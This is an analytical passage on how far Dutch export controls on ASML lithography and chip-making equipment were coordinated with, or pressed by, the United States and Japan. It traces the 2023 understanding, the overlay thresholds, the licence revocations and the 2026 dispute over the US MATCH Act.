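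Other outlets soon reported the agreement from their own sources. Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, cited several unnamed people in the New York Times, one of whom said that the agreement included some limits on DUV machines. The Associated Press had one source, according to Durbin and Madhani (2023), in *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*. White House spokesman John Kirby told reporters that national security adviser Jake Sullivan had led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials on emerging technologies, Ukraine and other matters, but would not say whether they had reached a deal on chips.

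Graves, who had reportedly raised DUV sales with the Dutch the previous summer, came closest to confirming the reported deal. "We can't talk about the deal right now," he told reporters on 31 January, and suggested that they ask the Japanese and the Dutch (Alper and Shepardson (2023)). ASML said on 28 January that governments still had to work out the measures and put them into legislation (ASML (2023)). Since several news organisations reported the same outcome and a senior American official called it a deal, there is little reason to doubt that the three governments had agreed on something, but it is much less clear how binding or detailed the agreement was.

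Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had yet to settle some details. This makes Schreinemacher's claim that the Dutch made their own assessment more plausible, since each government still had to choose the machines, thresholds and legal basis. But CSIS's sources also confirmed that the Dutch and Japanese would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and prevent their companies from backfilling. The second measure is hard to explain as the product of a purely Dutch security review, because it is defined by the gaps American companies leave.

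Secrecy suited all three governments. Rutte said on the day of the talks that the subject was so sensitive that his government would communicate about it "in a very limited way". CSIS thought that the parties hoped to make China less likely to retaliate, and that the Biden administration kept quiet out of respect for its allies' wishes. Secrecy also helped the Dutch cabinet because a published agreement with the United States about exports to China would have been hard to reconcile with its position that the Dutch measure was aimed at no country.

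CSIS also suggested that the American rules of October emphasized nuclear weapons and missiles partly to remind the Dutch that they could use Article 4 of the EU regulation without a vote in parliament or the European Council. The Dutch eventually relied on Article 9 instead, so any such hint had no effect.

### Japan's list and the Dutch answer

Japan was slower to commit publicly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted on 28 February that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had announced nothing. In March, after the Dutch announcement, Japan's trade minister still said the government had not decided on restrictions, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Japan remains in a state of limbo* (2023).

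The Japanese ministry published its list of 23 types of chip-making equipment on 31 March 2023, 23 days after Schreinemacher's letter. The controls took effect on 23 July, almost six weeks before the Dutch ones. Neither country's measure named China. Both governments had taken part in the same talks in January, and they announced new controls on similar equipment within a month of each other. Coordination is a much better explanation for this timing than separate decisions, though the two governments could have reached the same conclusion independently.

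Boutkan, another Volt MP, worried that the Dutch had bound themselves while Japan had not. He pointed out that Japan had supported the EUV ban when it hurt only ASML, a competitor of Japanese lithography companies, and asked what guarantee there was that Japan would join the measures the three countries "have agreed". In her answers of 11 April (Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van lid Boutkan (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*), Schreinemacher did not dispute that there was an agreement, but she offered no guarantee. She wrote that Japan decided its own policy, just as the Netherlands did. She mentioned the new Japanese list and said that she had stressed the importance of cooperation on export controls when she recently met the Japanese minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, in Japan.

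Boutkan then asked whether she would withdraw the Dutch measures if Japan adopted only measures that barely affected its own companies. She said no, because the cabinet made its own assessment of the interests involved. This is some of the better evidence for the Dutch account. If the controls had been only one side of a bargain, weak Japanese measures would have been a reason to drop them.

Her answer is limited evidence, however, because Japan had already published its list, so she risked little by refusing to withdraw. A government that had made a commitment to the United States would also have had reason to say no, whatever Japan did. And on Buitenhof she had wanted assurances that other countries would control the same technology, which suggests that Japan's actions mattered to her before the Dutch announcement, even if they could not change the decision afterwards.

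### China's reaction and the question of coercion

China blamed the United States well before the Dutch announced anything. The South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reported that in January Beijing accused Washington of acting out of "selfish hegemonic interest" and seeking to benefit at its allies' expense. Foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin urged "the relevant countries" to do the right thing and protect their own long-term interests. China had also filed a complaint against the October US rules at the World Trade Organization. When MPs asked in December whether the Netherlands might face a complaint too, the ministers declined to speculate.

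After the March letter, the Chinese ambassador, Tan, warned the Dutch cabinet through the Financieele Dagblad. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer on 21 April that his statements were his own responsibility. She promised continued dialogue and noted that trade between the two countries had been worth 73 billion euros in 2021. Chinese officials later called the June order an abuse of export controls. China had an obvious interest in portraying the Dutch as following US orders, since this might encourage them to resist the next request. Its accusations therefore add little evidence about how the cabinet decided.

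Some people in the Netherlands also alleged coercion and argued that the EU should use its anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate when another country uses economic pressure to force a policy change. Parliament rejected a motion from Volt, and Schreinemacher said the instrument did not apply because there was no economic coercion of a member state, according to IO+, a Dutch technology news site.

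Coercion normally involves a threat, and neither Bloomberg nor the New York Times reported one in January 2023. The United States did have ways to make refusal harder. In 2019 it was considering lowering the 25 percent threshold for American components, which could have brought more foreign machines under its jurisdiction. The October rules showed that it was prepared to regulate foreign-made chips, though, as Swanson noted, not yet the machines for making them. Dutch ministers would have known that the Americans might eventually act without their consent. This may have influenced them, but it is weaker evidence of coercion than a threat.

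The evidence of sustained pressure is stronger. Dick Schoof, who succeeded Rutte as prime minister in 2024, said in a January 2025 interview that "the Biden administration pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He also described the Netherlands and the United States as "aligned" on China. Schoof did not lead the cabinet that made the decision, but he had little to gain from exaggerating the pressure on it.

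Others emphasised shared concerns. Schreinemacher told Boutkan that Europe, the United States and partners in the Indo-Pacific largely agreed that they needed to protect their security with suitable chip measures. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, said in a speech at CSIS that Europe could not let China have the most advanced technologies, and saw strong agreement with the United States on this. These views are compatible with American pressure, since an ally that already shares the concern is easier to persuade and may need pushing mainly on timing or on how much business it is willing to lose.

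In the March letter, Schreinemacher said talks with partners had "also" shown the need for national measures, so the Dutch government itself acknowledged that other countries played a part. Dutch News' *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023) went further, describing the cabinet as "apparently responding to pressure from the US". Partners can contribute intelligence or technical knowledge without dictating a decision, and Schreinemacher cited the talks alongside the cabinet's own security analysis.

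Schreinemacher did not name the partners in her letter, but in her answers to Eppink a month later she listed the United States, Japan, South Korea and EU member states among the countries with which the Dutch discussed chip technology. The United States had reportedly been asking for DUV restrictions since the previous summer, and its talks with the Dutch and Japanese had ended in an understanding 40 days before the letter. The American request probably determined when the cabinet acted and why its review centred on immersion machines, even if ministers sincerely believed the security reasons they gave.

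## How far the Dutch controls matched the US rules, from 2023 to 2026

The Dutch and American texts agree closely on which lithography machines matter, and much less on how to treat a buyer. The United States revised its rules in October 2023, about six weeks after the Dutch order took effect. This is how the two sets of controls compared at the end of that year:

| | United States | Netherlands |
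|---|---|---|
| Target named | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | None; covers all exports out of the EU |
| Items | Lithography, many kinds of deposition, etching, annealing, cleaning and EUV mask equipment | Lithography, three kinds of deposition, EUV pellicles and machines for making them |
| Licence policy | Presumption of denial, with exceptions | Case-by-case review |
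| End-use control | Any item under US jurisdiction that is going to an advanced Chinese factory | None in the order; officials weigh end use in each application |
| Servicing and staff | US persons need a licence, with exceptions | Parts, software and technology need a licence, whoever does the work |
| Reach abroad | Some foreign-made machines, through their US parts | None |
| Starting date | October 2022, revised from 17 November 2023 | 1 September 2023 |

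The Dutch and US rules differ most in licence policy. The 2023 revision of the US rules kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories but set a presumption of approval for factories owned by companies from the United States or a close ally. The Dutch have published no presumption either way.

The revised US rules moved closer to the allies' position on staff by exempting people who work for companies based in allied countries, such as ASML's American engineers, from the licence requirement for US persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to remove a disincentive to employing Americans where allied governments "maintain or may establish appropriate controls", so it was already relying on governments such as the Dutch one for part of the controls.

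The numbering of the Dutch list is a small clue to where it came from. European and American control lists share a numbering system. Chip-making equipment comes under 3B001, and a letter marks each type. Until 2023 the letters ran from a to j. The June order in the Staatscourant added EUV pellicles as l and the machines that make them as m, but skipped k. Four months later the United States published a longer list, with equipment for making EUV masks at k, pellicles at l and pellicle machines at m. The Dutch list also numbers two deposition entries d.12 and d.19, although it has no other entries under d.

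The simplest explanation is that Dutch officials picked their entries from a longer draft that the Americans were also using, perhaps one meant for the Wassenaar Arrangement. Officials drawing up a purely national list would have had no obvious reason to skip the letter k. But this is only an inference, and the American entry numbers for deposition equipment were different.

### The line at 1.50 nanometres

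Both governments sorted immersion machines by dedicated chuck overlay, a measure of alignment accuracy in which a lower figure is better. The American rule of October 2023 has two bands, one for machines at 1.50 nm or less and another for those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The Dutch order of June 2023 covered only machines at 1.50 nm or less.

Neither text includes model names, but ASML identified the models in its own statements. The June order applied to the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i fell into the second band. ASML specified an overlay of 1.4 nm for the 2000i and only slightly more, 1.6 nm, for the 1980Di, a version of the 1980i.

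To cover the older machines, the United States had to lower its 25 percent threshold for American content, which had been too high to cover even an EUV machine in 2019. The October 2023 rule cut the threshold to zero for the second band, so a single controlled American part brought the whole machine under US law. ASML's machines easily met this test because their light sources came from San Diego.

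The zero threshold applied only if the machine was going to be used for advanced logic chips, so a memory factory could still buy one under the old threshold. It also did not apply if the country that first exported the machine had put it on its own control list. The bureau reasoned that a US control was unnecessary where an ally had an equivalent one. A footnote named Japan, which had listed immersion lithography equipment in July. It left out the Netherlands because the Dutch order, though already in force, covered machines only up to 1.50 nm.

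The Americans left the first band, which covered ASML's better machines, under the ordinary 25 percent threshold. The bureau did not say why, but the Dutch already required a licence for those machines. The zero threshold therefore applied to exactly the machines that the Dutch had left uncontrolled.

### An older machine bound for an advanced factory

Suppose a Chinese-owned factory that makes 14 nm processors orders an NXT:1980i from ASML, and American parts account for less than 25 percent of its value. The answer to whose licence ASML needed changed twice in two years:

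| Date of shipment | Dutch licence | US licence for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 September 2023 | No | No |
| 1 September to 16 November 2023 | No | No |
| 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | No | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| From 7 September 2024 | Yes, after case-by-case review | No, because the Dutch now list the machine |

The June order did not affect this sale. The Dutch government had decided that summer that the machine did not need a licence, but within five months the United States required one. For almost ten months, the US government decided whether a Dutch company could ship its machine from the Netherlands.

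The zero threshold did not apply to a factory making only older 28 nm chips, so ASML could ship the machine there without a licence from either government until September 2024. Since then, ASML has needed a Dutch licence. The Dutch requirement therefore covers more sales than the American one did, though it may well stop fewer of them.

### The debate of October 2023

Dutch MPs saw at once that the Americans had overridden Dutch policy. On 24 October 2023 they asked Schreinemacher to explain, according to The Next Web's *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine* (2023), which drew on the Financieele Dagblad. The article calls the machine the "NXT1930Di", evidently meaning the NXT:1980Di. Amhaouch, the Christian Democrat who had complained about shifting criteria the year before, said that the rules had been changed "unilaterally" and that the Netherlands was throwing away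 economic jewels.

Schreinemacher did not dispute the American claim to jurisdiction. She said the United States had the right to make its own security analysis, and pointed out that ASML had factories there and American suppliers. She expected the rule to affect sales to only six Chinese factories. She supports a countermeasure in the article as printed, but this is probably another slip, since the reasons she gave count against one.

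Her response is awkward for the Dutch case. In January she had said on television that the Netherlands would not sign on the dotted line. When the Americans went ahead without Dutch agreement in October, she defended their right to do so. She also dismissed the suggestion of economic motives, although she had acknowledged to Dassen a year earlier that they could play a part. The small number of factories may explain her restraint, because a public quarrel could have done more harm than the lost sales.

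She had also become more open to working through the EU. In November 2022 she had feared that the Dutch would lose out if their technology were handled at the European level. Now she planned to raise the American measures with other member states, and said that Europe was "a strong force, and we must use it".

### The licences revoked around New Year

ASML announced on 1 January 2024 that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for shipping the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and that this affected a small number of customers in China. Van Leeuwen, who was replacing Schreinemacher during her leave, was the responsible minister at the time.

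Bloomberg, again citing unnamed people, reported that the Biden administration had asked ASML to cancel some of its remaining shipments to China before the licences ran out. If the report is right, the case shows how the two governments depended on each other. These were first-band machines, so the zero threshold did not apply. The Americans therefore had no easy legal way to stop the shipments, and only a Dutch minister could revoke the licences.

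Dutch officials had already reviewed and approved these sales case by case before the revocation. They may have received new information about the buyers, but the timing makes the American request a likelier reason for the reversal.

### The Dutch adopt the second band

On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher in July, extended the licence requirement to the older machines with one day's notice. Her amendment, *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2024), added lithography equipment with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, exactly the limits in the US rules.

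Klever presented the decision as her own and cited technological advances and the geopolitical context. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," she said in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The government stressed that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was not a ban. It expected nine applications at first and five a year after that.

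The explanatory note does not mention the United States. In it, the government correctly argues that the older machines can also help to make chips for advanced military uses, but it does not explain why the limit should be 2.40 nm or what had changed since it left these machines out in June 2023. The American rule accounts for both the limit and the timing.

But by copying the US rule, the Dutch also regained the power to approve or refuse each sale, although Washington had settled which machines needed a licence. The October 2023 rule had in effect let allies decide on the licences if they listed the machines themselves. Klever listed them, and ASML said that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

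The same amendment also widened the controls on atomic layer deposition equipment, though this change drew less notice. One entry covers equipment with a heated vessel for the chemicals. Under the 2023 order, the entry applied only if the vessel was designed for temperatures above 45 °C, and Klever lowered the threshold to 30 °C. The government described the changes outside lithography as technical and textual.

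### Exemption and renewed pressure

In December 2024 the United States claimed jurisdiction over much more foreign-made chip equipment, including machines made with American technology or containing chips made with it. Almost any modern machine would meet that test. The United States exempted exports from a list of countries whose controls it considered comparable to its own, including the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption gave the Dutch more room to decide for themselves, but the United States drew up the list and could change it.

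In January 2025 Klever announced a Dutch licence requirement for certain measuring and inspection equipment, which took effect on 1 April. In November 2025 the EU added several kinds of chip-making equipment to its common list, and the Netherlands amended its national order again. Schreinemacher had regretted the lack of a common list in 2022, and the EU's additions went some way towards one.

None of this satisfied the US government. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing that other countries must not "undermine US export controls by backfilling", and threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not align their controls with those of the US. Van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, noted that Kessler did not say which controls the allies were failing to match. He suggested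 that Kessler might have meant servicing, because the Dutch reportedly still allowed companies to maintain and repair machines in China.

Stopping new sales but continuing to service existing machines would leave a substantial gap, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and with these the buyer can keep its factory running. The Dutch order gives the minister some control over this by requiring a licence for specially designed parts, but the minister can grant one.

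### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would turn Kessler's threat into law. It would press allies to adopt country-specific controls, chiefly on China, with a presumption of denial. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the bill targets immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their controls. If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers.

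The American rationale is the longstanding worry about backfilling. That worry is partly justified, because the Dutch and American rules still differ on licence policy and servicing even where they list the same machine. The Dutch may require a licence for an export and still grant it when the Americans want it refused.

Accepting the bill's terms would require the Dutch to give up the country-neutral form of their controls and the case-by-case review that Schreinemacher had defended. In November, the government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told MPs on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". As a D66 MP in December 2022, he was among those who asked Schreinemacher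 whether the cabinet had secretly agreed to American restrictions.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected that it was unilateral and reached beyond US jurisdiction, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in playing up the quarrel, but the remarks are consistent with what Sjoerdsma said in parliament.

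The bill could also cost ASML far more than the Dutch controls of 2023 were expected to. Sjoerdsma warned that the company might be unable to do business in China at all, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. The Dutch MP Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous for ASML". That may overstate the harm to a company that had just reported record quarterly sales of 11.7 billion euros, thanks to demand for AI chips.

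This time the Dutch sought European support. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the US bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's account of a Politico report. Germany has its own industrial stake, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls were effective and had no leakage. The US, however, objects mainly to sales and servicing that European governments allow, rather than to leakage.

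Supporters of the bill wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Sjoerdsma said in late November that its passage was not certain but that the cabinet was preparing for it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of measures for the defence package that would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counted three measures and described the main one as a ban on selling Nvidia's most powerful processors, which would not affect ASML's machines. Congress had not published the package by 4 December, and the MATCH Act was not law.
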